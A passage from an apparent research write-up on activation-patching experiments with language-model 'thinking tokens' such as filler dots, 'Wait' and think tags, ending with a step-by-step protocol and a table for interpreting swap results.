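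Kang and colleagues suspected that the early layers detect an inconsistency and that attention then shifts away from the altered number. To test this, they changed the digit in the text again but fixed the attention pattern to one from ordinary runs on other problems. The model gave the altered sum 73.3% of the time, up from 21.1% when attention could adjust. Fixing attention to a pattern from other altered runs gave 14.7%, so fixing attention doesn't by itself explain the increase.

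The same thing could happen with dots. Donor dots conflict with the question, and transplanting them at every layer could allow the early layers to detect the conflict. If so, the full-swap rates of 13% and 6.4% may underestimate how much the model relies on its dots in normal use. A simple check would be to repeat the transplant in the middle layers only. Freezing attention is another option, but it also puts the model in an unusual state, so 73.3% isn't necessarily closer to the truth than 21.1%.

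A model that keeps writing after an intervention has more chances to undo it. In another test, Kang and colleagues changed a step and let the model continue freely. They labelled 60 continuations by hand. The model openly corrected the error in 73.3% of them, sometimes starting with "Wait". In 13.3%, it carried on with the wrong numbers but still gave the correct answer.

These experiments can make part of a network look less or more important than it is. Kang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which researchers disabled one part of a network and it looked useless because another part compensated. They also cite work showing that a patch can make an unimportant activation look important by activating a normally dormant pathway. A null result therefore doesn't prove that a position is idle, and a positive result needs controls.

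### A protocol for any thinking token

These experiments suggest a common procedure for dots, pause tokens, words such as "Wait" and think tags.

1. Choose pairs of questions that differ in one intermediate value and line up token by token. Run both without changes and keep the pairs that the model answers correctly.
2. Replace the keys and values at the thinking token, leave the text as it is, and recompute every position after it. For a "Wait" in the middle of some reasoning, force the following text to stay the same in both runs, so that the model can't write the missing value out again.
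3. Record the logits of the target's answer, the donor's answer and a few nearby numbers, and count how often the model switches to each.
4. Repeat the swap with other donors: one with the same value but a different question, like barium for Beethoven, one with an unrelated question, and a random vector of the same size.
5. Make the same swap at ordinary tokens nearby, such as the last words of the question. If they have the same effect, the thinking token has no special role.
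6. Vary the layers and the positions. Report all of them, including those where nothing happened.
7. Weaken the information in the question, for example by averaging its activations over many different numbers, and test whether the thinking token's contents are enough to produce the answer.

| Result of the swap | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The donor's answer rises, and a different question with the same value has the same effect | The answer depends on a stored value |
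| The donor's answer rises, but only with a donor that asks for the same kind of fact | The token passes on part of the question, such as a name |
| Any donor with the same token leaves the answer and the accuracy unchanged | The token is a cue, or the model has a backup |
| The answer changes to unrelated numbers, and random vectors do the same | The patch damaged the calculation |

We can run the same procedure on an empty think block as on a row of dots, with the model answering in a single number. But the procedure should test the opening tag, the closing tag, the newlines after it and the opening word "Okay" separately.

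When the think tag is left open, the final answer is a poor measure of what is stored at the tag, and the length of the reasoning can reveal only an estimate of difficulty. To look for anything more specific, an experimenter could swap what is stored at the tag between the prompts "tungsten plus carbon" and "iron plus carbon", force the reply to begin with "The first atomic number is", and check whether the swap makes 26, iron's atomic number, more likely in the tungsten prompt.
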